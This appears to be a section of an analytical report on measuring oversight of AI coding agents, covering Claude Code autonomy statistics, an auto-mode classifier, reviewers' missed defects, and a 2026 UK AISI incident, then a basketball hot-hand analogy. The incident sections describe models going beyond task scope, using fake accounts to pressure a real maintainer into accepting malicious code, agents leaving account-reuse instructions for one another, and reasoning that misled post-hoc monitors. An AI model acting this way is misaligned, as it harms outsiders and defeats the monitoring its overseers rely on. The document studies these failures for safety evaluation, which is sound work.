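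The two measures also affect each other, because an interruption ends a turn and a longer turn leaves more time to interrupt. If a user interrupts at a constant rate of λ per minute, the chance of an interruption in a turn that would otherwise last T minutes is 1 − e^(−λT). For this chance to rise from 5% to 9%, λT must rise from 0.051 to 0.094. Turns 84% longer would therefore account for the whole increase with no change in λ. Counting interruptions per minute of work would remove this effect.

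### Rival explanations

At least four explanations fit both trends.

| Explanation | Why the longest turns grew | Why interruptions rose with experience | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changed | A better agent gets further before it needs help | A worse agent needs more correction | Old and new models on the same tasks, assigned at random |
| Tasks got harder | Bigger jobs take longer | The agent more often lacks something it needs | Both measures for tasks of equal difficulty |
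| Users supervise differently | Users let the agent continue for longer | Users interrupt where they once refused permission | Refusals and interruptions counted together |
| Different users remain | People with long jobs make up more of the data | People who always interrupted more keep using the product | The same people followed from their first session |

The smooth rise in turn length is only weak evidence against the explanation that the agent improved. People need time to learn that a new model can handle longer jobs, so a sudden improvement could produce a gradual increase. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A better agent would explain both changes, but so would staff learning to give clearer instructions. The fall in interventions does not contradict the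 rise from 5% to 9%, because the fall is measured per session over several months, while the rise is measured per turn and compares beginners with experienced users.

Harder tasks probably explain little of the rise in interruptions. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), users interrupt only slightly more on complex tasks than on simple ones, while the agent checks in about twice as often. Task choice could matter more for turn length. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suggests that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

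A change in how users supervise the agent could explain much more of the four-point rise in interruptions. A user who approves each step can object by refusing permission, but a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt. According to figures Anthropic published in August, users refused about 3% of permission prompts. If refusals are independent of each other, a turn with only two prompts has about a 6% chance of containing one, which is larger than the rise in interruptions. Experienced users may therefore object less often in total, even though they interrupt more.

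The last explanation is that people who auto-approve from the start may be more likely to become heavy users. Anthropic's comparison by experience covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five sessions a day. Suppose 20% of newcomers auto-approve everything from the start, the rest never do, and the first group is three times as likely to reach 750 sessions. Auto-approvers would then make up 43% of those who get there (0.6 ÷ 1.4), similar to the share in Anthropic's data, even though no user had changed their behavior or learned to trust the agent.

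Developers differ enough in how much independence they give coding agents to make it plausible that users change how closely they watch. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work explained 2.1%. They surveyed each developer only once, so the results don't show how much individuals change with experience.

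Changes in who takes part have already undermined one experiment on coding tools. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that AI reduced the time returning participants spent on tasks by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. The estimated reduction for new recruits was 4%. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, mainly because more developers declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI (quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

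A growing user base can also lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. If newcomers produced half of all turns and none of the very long ones, the 99.9th percentile for all users would equal the 99.8th percentile for established users. The 99.9th percentile would therefore fall even though nobody had changed their behavior.

Anthropic also concludes that models could handle more autonomy than users give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It compares the 99.9th-percentile turn length, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But as Anthropic notes, METR's figure is the time a human would need, and an agent might finish such a task in well under 42 minutes. The conclusion may be right, but testing it would require giving agents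 longer jobs than their users would have chosen and checking the results.

### Auto mode returns control by a written rule

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most consequential actions instead of the user and blocks those it flags as dangerous or outside the user's request. When an action is blocked, the agent usually tries another approach.

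If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. Users cannot change either threshold. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the total keeps accumulating through the session until it reaches 20 and triggers a pause (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*).

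The rule responds to blocks, which are an imperfect sign of bad behavior. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so harmless work in an unusual setup can trigger a pause. The total number of blocks also depends on session length. If the classifier blocks 1% of actions, the twentieth block comes after about 2,000 actions on average, more than a short session contains. Pauses per session could therefore become more common just because people gave the agent longer jobs.

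Even so, the history is much easier to interpret when the rule changes the level of oversight than when a user does. The logs that organisations can export from Claude Code record each change of mode, with the old mode, the new one and a trigger. When a user switches by keyboard, the trigger is just the name of the shortcut, "shift_tab", whether the user saw a mistake, started a sensitive job or grew tired of prompts. Under the rule, the reason for a pause is the preceding series of blocks. Anthropic records the classifier's verdict on individual actions in the exported logs of Cowork, its agent for general office work. Wherever such verdicts are available, an analyst can count the blocks and work out why control went back to a person.

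Even when the reason for a pause is known, interactive sessions alone can't show its effect, because every session with three consecutive blocks gets a prompt and there are no similar sessions that continued without one. Weighting sessions by their chance of each setting doesn't help, since the chance of continuing without a prompt is zero. Unattended runs offer a partial comparison, because there is nobody to ask, so the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working. But people probably choose different tasks for unattended runs. Anthropic could measure the effect more cleanly by randomly setting the threshold at three blocks for some sessions and five for others.

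The new default also makes the earlier measures unreliable. Auto mode nudges the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, so turns may have become longer in August even with the same model and users. The change could still help with measurement, because Anthropic made it on a fixed date, regardless of what the agent had done in any session, and initially left Enterprise customers to opt in. Comparing how behavior changed among Enterprise customers and among users who got the new default would estimate the default's effect, provided nothing else affected the two groups differently at the time.

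Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with evidence of uneven quality. The best evidence is an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command planted in it. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The classifier missed only six of the commands that testers caught, so using both would have stopped 89.6%. The testers also became less careful, catching about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users may do better because they are working on their own code and have more to lose, but the gap between the testers and the classifier is very large.

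Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But if the system flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rate of such harm across all sessions would be higher in auto mode. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but the people who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway.

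### Confident reviewers who miss defects

How to interpret all these figures depends on whether experienced users supervise better or just less. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automated systems weakens the skills and attention that oversight needs, and that repeated prompts cause "approval fatigue". The testers' falling catch rate supports the claim about fatigue, though only within a single session.

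A permission prompt in the log is also poor evidence that anyone read it. Users approve 97% of prompts in Claude Code, though those approvals might all be correct. Wu and colleagues found that even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Only 20% of all respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents did. The survey's figures are self-reported, and its sample does not represent the profession.

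Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how well people review an agent's code. Each of 36 participants did six short Python tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a defect that failed the supplied checks in another, and had a silent defect that passed them in the remaining one. The researchers warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

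Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing their first results. Their average confidence that the code met every requirement barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. When they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of cases. In 65 of 71 cases they did more than run the required checks, but their targeted checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35, and in five of those they did not recognize what the evidence meant.

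These detection rates greatly affect any success rate that relies on human review. Suppose 20% of an agent's work is defective, reviewers never reject good work, and everything they accept counts as a success. If reviewers catch a share d of the defects, the recorded success rate is 1 − 0.2d. This is 94.4% at the first-round detection rate and 89.7% at the second-round rate, so the same agent looks worse when reviewers catch more defects. But if reviewers fix the defects they catch, the released code improves, from 14.4% defective to 9.7%.

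The kind of task matters even more. Participants fixed 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another. With a defect rate of 20% in both, the recorded success rates would be 98.4% and 85%. An agent that moves to tasks with less visible defects could therefore appear to improve a great deal. Asking reviewers how confident they are would not correct this. Time spent is a somewhat better sign. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved the defect and 5.8 when they did not, but part of the extra time may have gone into fixing it. A more direct correction is to plant known defects in the work, as the researchers did here, and count how many the reviewers find on each kind of task.

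Reviewers' attention may also change with the agent's latest result. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. If it holds more widely, recorded failures will tend to cluster, because one obvious failure makes the reviewer more likely to notice the next flaw. An analyst could mistake such a cluster for a period when the agent made more errors, even if its error rate was constant.

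## The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 incident and the models tested after it

Safety testers often loosen oversight to find out what a model can do without it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, did this in July 2026 when it gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on two simulated networks, where each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI gave the models access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which screen the public version of Mythos 5.

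In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the challenge. It used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, but human reviewers noticed the problem and the code was never added. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

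UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 (3%).

These are poor estimates of propensity, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Some runs also had faulty task instructions that forbade the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where the challenge could be solved within the rules.

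### What the testers changed

UK AISI tightened its oversight after the incident. It now requires a justification for internet access, is introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run, and checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

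These changes are sensible, but they make later incident counts uninformative about the models. A model with the same propensities as Mythos 5 would not attack an outside project if it could not reach one. Solvable challenges may also reduce the propensity itself, because a model has less reason to look for another way in.

More thorough searching raises the count instead. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its own cybersecurity tests had reached real systems. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident in them, dating from January. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious.

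Anthropic also added tests to its pre-release checks, including a challenge with no permitted solution, and set requirements for outside partners who run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. When it tested new monitors, it found that those that read a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. An incident rate based on such monitors would make a model look safer if the model wrongly described its targets as simulated.

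### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have attacked them only because it thought they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's October report (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested this by replaying the incident. In long tasks, software periodically summarizes an agent's earlier work, and the agent continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change, removed wording that described real people as simulated, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated the response to each action, so nothing reached the internet.

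They then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, in steps of two, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the challenge. They ran each of ten models 25 times at each of the nine levels, for 225 runs per model.

The clarifications did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. The model continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications, even though with only about four, it answered more often than not, when asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The rate fell, to 3 runs in 25, only when the researchers added a section explicitly forbidding the attack. Asking a model to judge an action is therefore a poor way to measure how often it will take that action. The answers can also depend on the audience. In its study of the package incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm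 when told that no outside observer would see its reply.

Other models behaved similarly, though less consistently. Across all ten models, 42% of runs continued the attack or prepared to. If Mythos 5 continued in nearly all of its runs, the other nine averaged about 36%. Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 often continued, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

The replay measures whether a model continues an attack already under way, which is narrower than a general propensity to attack. Every model started with a summary that described a plan Mythos 5 had made and partly carried out, and that recommended further steps. A model that would never have started such an attack might still continue one.

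### A hundred new scenarios

To see how often models would launch an attack themselves, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 cybersecurity challenges in which Opus 5 simulated the environment. Each began with a summary of failed attempts at the permitted target. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and used the models' written reasoning to classify why they stopped short of doing so.

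| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
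| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 probably scored zero for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so it might attack when doing so is easier. It often did attack in the replay, where much of the work was already done. Opus 5.5 mostly cited the limits of the task or the harm, and it did not attack in the replay either. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low because the model ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

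### From fewer attacks to a lower propensity

The three Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often in these scenarios. Concluding that they are less inclined to attack real outsiders requires several premises, some much better supported than others.

The comparison is reasonably fair. All the models faced the same scenarios with their cyber classifiers off, so the restrictions that UK AISI introduced after July cannot explain the difference. Chance cannot explain it either, because Mythos 5's 60% would have a margin of error of about 10 points even if repeated runs of a scenario were so alike that each scenario counted only once. The written reasoning also does not suggest that the newer models stopped mainly because they could not go further.

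It is much less certain that the newer Claude models would behave the same way outside a test. They raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they would respect their limits, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment, whereas XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

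Some arithmetic shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share g of runs and never attacks in those. If it attacks in a share u of the remaining runs, the recorded rate is

R = (1 − g)·u, so u = R ÷ (1 − g).

Opus 5's recorded attack rate is 1%. If it recognised the test in half of its runs and never attacked in those runs, its attack rate in the other half would be 2%. If it recognised the test in nine-tenths of them, the rate in the rest would be 10%. For that rate to match Mythos 5's 60%, Opus 5 would have to recognise the test in 98.3% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise it in 99.4%.

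Recognition could be that widespread, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down. When researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test was for, 45% of its answers mentioned alignment, although the question may have prompted some of them. But the effects of recognition measured elsewhere are smaller. When Qi and colleagues told models they were being evaluated, the rate of distorted records fell by about a fifth. This is only a rough guide, because the models and the task were different. Still, it seems likely that the newer Claude models really are less inclined to launch this kind of attack, though the figures do not show by how much.

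The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the scenario. Anthropic built a simulated challenge, modelled on its own package incident, whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. This drop is less than threefold, compared with at least sixtyfold in UK AISI's scenarios. Both newer models also frequently continued the attack in the replay. A customer who gave them an impossible task could see far higher rates of bad behavior than the 1% and 0.3% in the table.

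### Thinking the world is simulated

A model can also suspect that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting a test of its alignment. This would tend to bias the figures in the opposite direction, since a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may attack more readily than it would in a real system. In Anthropic's challenge, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In 89% of runs of UK AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for the same reason.

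But such a statement is not always a reason to dismiss the attack that follows. In July, Mythos 5 said the same about a real maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for the maintainer being simulated. One was that the project contained a file meant for an AI coding assistant, but such a file is just as likely if a human developer uses an assistant. In the replay with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as its attack went on. Asked to review what Mythos 5 had seen along the way, Opus 5 judged that the evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the challenge in 18 of 25 runs, and towards a link in only one.

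The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. If they are right, the model may say the target is simulated partly because it has decided to attack, and analysts who exclude those runs would remove the behavior they want to count. Such statements also occur in real use. According to the report, OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

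### Separating better training from recognition of the test

The most direct evidence for better training comes from Anthropic, which added more alignment exercises to a model's reinforcement learning (training by reward) and found less biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two released models that differ in many ways, because Anthropic changed the training itself. However, the test measured biased reasoning rather than attacks, and a model might recognise this test too. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's bias.

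A model is less likely to recognize a test that replays a real session, because the session contains the untidy details of actual work instead of an invented scenario. The replay of the July incident had this advantage only until the simulator took over. Järviniemi and colleagues think that even in this replay, Opus 5.5 may have made no attacks partly because it was more suspicious that it was in an alignment test.

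Another approach is to compare runs in which a model voiced suspicion with runs in which it did not, but UK AISI's scenarios provide little data for this. Opus 5 attacked in about five of 500 runs (1%), and Mythos 5.1 attacked in one of 300. Mythos 5 attacked often enough for a comparison, but it voiced suspicion in only about two of the 100 runs for which the researchers had its full reasoning.

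Even with more data, this comparison would be confounded. A scenario that crudely tempts the model is easier to recognise as a test, and the wrongdoing in it is also easier to spot and refuse. Attacks would then be rarer in runs where the model suspected a test, even if suspicion prevented none. Comparing repeated runs of the same scenario would remove some of this bias. Randomly adding or removing details that make a scenario look like a test would be better, provided the details did not also change how harmful or difficult the attack appeared.

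Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. They compare its internal activations on prompts that look like tests with those on prompts from ordinary use, find a pattern that distinguishes the two, and subtract that pattern while the model works. If attacks then become more common, recognition was probably preventing some of them. Anthropic included experiments of this kind in its June System Card, before it released Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. To learn whether recognition explains those models' lower attack rates, researchers would need to suppress it in them on the same scenarios.

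The main objection is that suppression may change more than the model's recognition of tests. Prompts that look like alignment tests also tend to involve wrongdoing, so the pattern may partly represent caution about harm. Subtracting it could make a model more dangerous for reasons unrelated to tests. Strong suppression can also make a model less competent, which might lower the attack rate because a long attack needs many steps to go right.

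Subtracting a random pattern of the same strength would show how much any disturbance of that strength affects behavior. Researchers could also apply the suppression to replays of ordinary sessions where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If its behavior changes there too, the suppression is probably affecting something other than recognition. If the attack rate does not change, they would still need to check that the model can no longer tell it is in a test, for instance by asking it afterwards what the task was for.

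## Basketball and baseball: defenders who respond to a player in form

Many basketball fans, players and coaches believe in the "hot hand", meaning that a player who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next one. Researchers have tested this belief since 1985, and much of their disagreement is about how defenders respond. Defenders guard a player in form more closely, which makes the next shot harder, much as reviewers watch an AI model more closely after it misbehaves. Basketball is useful for studying this problem because the leagues record every attempt and players take some shots with no defender.

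### The 1985 study and its assumption

Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky studied field goals (shots in open play) by the Philadelphia 76ers, free throws by the Boston Celtics, and shots by Cornell's teams in an experiment. They looked for a positive correlation between one shot and the next and found none. They concluded that the hot hand was an illusion, and the "hot hand fallacy" became a standard example of people seeing patterns in chance.

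The authors knew that a dunk is easier than a long jump shot, but they argued that a coin-tossing model still worked if each player drew every shot at random from a collection of easy and hard ones. *Heat Check* (Bocskocsky, Ezekowitz and Stein, 2014) identifies this random selection as the assumption on which the conclusion depends. If shots get harder after a success, an unchanged success rate means that the player is shooting better. A player who normally makes 45% of his shots will still make 45% if his chance on any given shot rises by five percentage points but he takes shots that are five points harder. The two changes cancel, as in the thermostat example.

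### Controlling for the difficulty of each shot

Bocskocsky and colleagues tested the assumption on more than 83,000 shots from the 2012–13 NBA season. Cameras in 15 arenas recorded the positions of the ball and all ten players 25 times a second. The researchers used these data to build a model that predicts the chance of making each shot. It uses the shot's location and type, the nearest defender's distance, angle and height, the state of the game, and the shooter's identity. A version fitted to the first half of the season predicted success rates in the second half well, except for some of the hardest shots.

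They then measured a player's form as the share of the last four shots that went in, minus the share the model predicted. This gives more credit for making hard shots. One player in the data made five easy shots out of five when the model predicted 87%, which is 13 points better than expected. Another made only three of five hard shots, but the model had predicted 35%, so the result was 25 points better than expected.

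| Effect of one more make than expected in the last four shots | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chance of making the next shot, ignoring its difficulty | −0.5 |
| Chance the model predicts from the next shot's difficulty | −1.0 |
| Chance of making the next shot at equal difficulty | +0.5 |

Players in form took harder shots, which more than offset a small improvement in their shooting. The improvement was about half a percentage point, or about 1.2% of the average success rate of 45%. In an earlier conference abstract, Bocskocsky and colleagues gave the effect as 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points, more than twice the full paper's figure.

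Even the smaller estimate is weak evidence. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.0 points, and its sign depends on how form is defined. When the researchers measured form as the plain share of recent shots made, the estimate at equal difficulty was −0.6 points. They reasonably prefer their own measure, because the plain share counts a run of easy shots as good form.

The paper acknowledges a problem with its difficulty model, which estimates how hard a shot is from how often players make it. If players take hard shots mainly when they are hot, they make those shots more often than they otherwise would, and the model underestimates how hard the shots are. This would make a hot hand harder to detect, so it cannot explain the positive estimate.

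### Defenders and shooters both make the next shot harder

*Heat Check* found that when players had made one more of their last four shots, they shot from 0.57 feet farther away and the nearest defender stood 0.05 feet closer. Either the shooter or the defender could have caused each change. A confident player may try a longer shot, or a defender may keep the player away from the basket. The gap may be smaller because the defender moved closer or because the shooter took a shot they would normally have passed up.

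Some decisions are made by only one team. In *Hot Shots*, Lantis and Nesson (2019) examined 12 NBA seasons. They found that after a player made a field goal, the opposing team was five percentage points more likely to call a timeout in the next two minutes and two percentage points more likely to substitute a player. The shooter was five percentage points more likely to take the team's next shot, and took their own next shot almost 20 seconds sooner. Both teams therefore acted as if the hot hand were real.

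Lantis and Nesson cite earlier work, including studies by Csapo and Raab, that also found reactions on both sides. An experiment with video clips examined the defenders' intentions more directly. Eighteen professional coaches chose a defense after each clip and increased the pressure significantly more often when the player had just been on a streak. Twenty players who imagined themselves as the shooter chose to shoot more often after a streak if the pressure was low, but under heavy pressure they chose to pass regardless of the earlier shots. The experiment shows what coaches would order, though not how well a team would carry it out during a game.

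The shooter's own choices may account for more of the added difficulty than the defenders' response does. In the two seasons for which Lantis and Nesson had data on defenders' positions, the nearest defender stood only 0.07 feet (less than an inch) closer after a make. Across all 12 seasons, players took their next shot from about 1.5 feet farther away after one make and more than three feet farther after four in a row. But defenders can also force a player to shoot from farther out, so these distances do not cleanly separate the shooter's choices from the defenders' response.

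An analyst estimating a player's form has to control for all the added shot difficulty, whether the shooter or the defense caused it. An analyst estimating what the defense achieved has to remove the part that the shooter chose. The same problem arises with coding agents when users give a trusted agent bigger jobs and also watch it less closely.

### Shots that nobody defends

Free throws come from a fixed distance, and defenders may not block them. Lantis and Nesson compared about 517,000 free throws with about 2,074,000 field goals by the same players in the same games. Players made 78% of free throws that followed a make and 72% of those that followed a miss. Most of this gap exists because good shooters make more free throws, so they take more of the shots that follow a make. After the researchers controlled for characteristics including each player's shooting in other games, the gap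 fell to 2.1 percentage points. After four makes in a row, the next free throw was 4.5 points more likely to go in.

Field goals showed no such effect. After one make, the chance of making the next field goal was practically unchanged, and after three in a row it was 0.6 points lower.

This pattern fits the idea that defenders and harder shots hide the hot hand in open play, but there are other explanations. A player's consecutive field goals are on average more than three and a half minutes and nearly 16 feet apart. The delay alone probably does not remove the effect, because the effect was only slightly larger, at 2.4 points, for free throws that immediately followed another. The variety of shots is a more plausible cause, since a player who has found the rhythm of one repeated movement may gain nothing from it on a different shot.

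If close defending hid the effect, controlling for the defender's position should have revealed it. Lantis and Nesson added this control for their two seasons with the extra data, and the estimates became slightly more negative. This is evidence against a large hidden effect, unless defenders respond mainly in ways the data do not record.

Lantis and Nesson also think the method in *Heat Check* probably biases the result, because the regression uses a shot's predicted difficulty instead of its actual characteristics. They also warn against comparing a player with an average that includes the shots under study. Suppose a player makes four shots out of ten. If one shot went in, the other nine contain three makes, a rate of 33%. If it missed, the other nine contain four, a rate of 44%. The player therefore seems to do worse after a success even if form does not exist. For a player with 200 shots,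 the gap is half a percentage point, as large as the effect in *Heat Check*. Lantis and Nesson avoid this by taking each player's average from other games.

Experiments without defenders have found larger effects. Miller and Sanjurjo (2014), in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, had eight Spanish semi-professionals shoot repeatedly from one place. They invited back the player who had looked hottest in the first session, and he took 300 shots in each of six sessions. His hot hand appeared in nearly all of them, including those held six months later. They describe the effects for individual players as equivalent to the difference between the median and the best professional three-point shooter. Some other players shot worse after a success, so an average over many players can hide large individual effects.

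### When defense equalizes success rates

The economists Brett Green and Jeffrey Zwiebel developed the defensive explanation into a theory of when a hot hand should be visible. In *The Hot-Hand Fallacy*, they argue that a basketball team can move defenders between opponents until each opponent has about the same chance of scoring. A baseball team has much less scope to do this, because batters come up one at a time and there are no fielders guarding other batters who could be moved.

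A simplified model shows what this predicts. Let player i's chance of scoring be

qᵢ − c·dᵢ

where qᵢ is the chance with no defensive attention, dᵢ is the share of the team's attention that the player receives, and c is the effect of full attention. The shares add up to 1. A sensible defense moves attention towards whoever has the best chance of scoring, until all n players have the same chance,

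v = (Σqᵢ − c) ÷ n.

If one player's q rises by h, v rises by only h ÷ n. On a team of five, a shooter who improves by 10 percentage points scores only 2 percentage points more often, and so do the four teammates, because the defense now guards them a little less. The shooter's success rate never rises above theirs. A batter who improves by 10 percentage points would keep nearly all of the gain, because the defense can't draw extra resources from anywhere else.

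Priceonomics (2014) relays some evidence for equalization. The median shooting percentage of the NBA's 20 top scorers was slightly below that of the average starting player. Zwiebel offered the star Kobe Bryant as an example in The Stanford Daily's *Researchers investigate hot streaks in sports*. But top scorers choose harder shots and shoot when no good option remains, so their percentages would be modest even if defenders guarded everyone alike.

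The teammates provide a better test. In Lantis and Nesson's data, when a player made a shot and a teammate took the next one, the defender stood farther from the teammate, as the theory predicts. But the team's expected points from its next shot fell by 0.017, and by more after longer streaks. The theory predicts a rise, because a better shooter cannot hurt a team that chooses its shots well. A correct response by defenders to a real improvement therefore cannot explain the drop by itself. The drop came from the player who had just scored, who may have become overconfident and taken shots that a teammate should have had.

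### How large is the effect in baseball?

Green and Zwiebel tested their idea on 12 years of Major League Baseball data. They found a hot hand in all ten statistics they examined, including batting averages, home runs and strikeouts. Its effect was between half and one standard deviation of player ability. According to *Why the “Hot Hand” May Be Real After All* (Andrews, 2014), the study covered two million at-bats and judged form mainly by a player's last 25. A hot batter was 30% more likely to hit a home run than a cold one, and had an on-base percentage 25 to 30 points higher. A point is a thousandth, so the hot batter reached base one extra time in every 33 to 40 attempts.

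Others have found far smaller effects. Baseball Prospectus compared an average batter who had reached base in 70% of the last ten attempts with one who had done so in 10%. The hot batter would get one extra hit every few thousand attempts, and using the last 25 or 100 attempts gave similar results. FanGraphs' *The Enigma* reports that hot batters gain about three points over neutral ones on a scale of overall batting value. That is roughly a tenth of Green and Zwiebel's figure, though theirs compares hot batters with cold ones.

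The choice of baseline probably explains part of the disagreement. FanGraphs first called a batter hot if he hit much better over 20 games than his average for the whole season. Batters were hot in 18.2% of all 20-game stretches, but in only 8.9% of those that followed a hot one. The second figure was low because the season average included the later games, so a batter who stayed hot raised the average and his first stretch no longer counted as hot. When FanGraphs used the previous year's batting as the baseline, batters were hot in 21.7% of all stretches and 24.8% of those that followed a hot one.

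Readers of the article pointed out that the new baseline can mislead in the other direction. A batter who has permanently improved since last year will look hot for months. Green and Zwiebel controlled for each player's underlying ability, but if an injury or new technique changes that ability for part of a season, some of the change can still look like a streak. Their estimate may therefore combine short spells of form with slower changes. An operator watching an AI model would want to detect both, but might respond differently to each.

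Because the size of the effect is so uncertain, baseball only weakly supports the claim that defenders hide the hot hand in basketball. Baseball teams also react to some extent. Green and Zwiebel found that teams responded to hot opponents about as much as the evidence justified, except that they overreacted to the last five attempts.

### Could defenders hide a large effect?

Sceptics think it improbable that defenders and shooters would offset the hot hand so consistently, for many players over many seasons. They also point out that controlling for shot difficulty has revealed only a small effect.

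Even a large hot hand would leave only a small trace in the results for defenders to cancel, contrary to the first objection. This is because a made shot is weak evidence that the player is hot. Suppose a player makes 45% of shots normally and 60% when hot, and is hot a fifth of the time, in spells that last for several shots. A make raises the chance that the player is hot from 20% to 25%, while a miss lowers it to about 15%. The next shot then goes in 48.75% of the time after a make and 47.31% after a miss, a difference of only 1.4 percentage points, even though being hot adds 15. Defenders who react to makes and misses therefore have little to offset, and they need not offset it exactly, because a small remainder would be hard to tell from chance.

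The second objection is harder to dismiss. In the same example, a player who has made three of the last four shots is 1.7 percentage points more likely to make the next one than a player who has made two. *Heat Check* estimated a difference of 0.5 percentage points for shots of equal difficulty, with an upper limit of about 1.0. If its controls work, hot spells in NBA games must be weaker, rarer or shorter than in the example. But the cameras recorded only where defenders' bodies were, not whether their arms were up. If defenders raise their arms more often against players in form, the estimate misses part of the effect.

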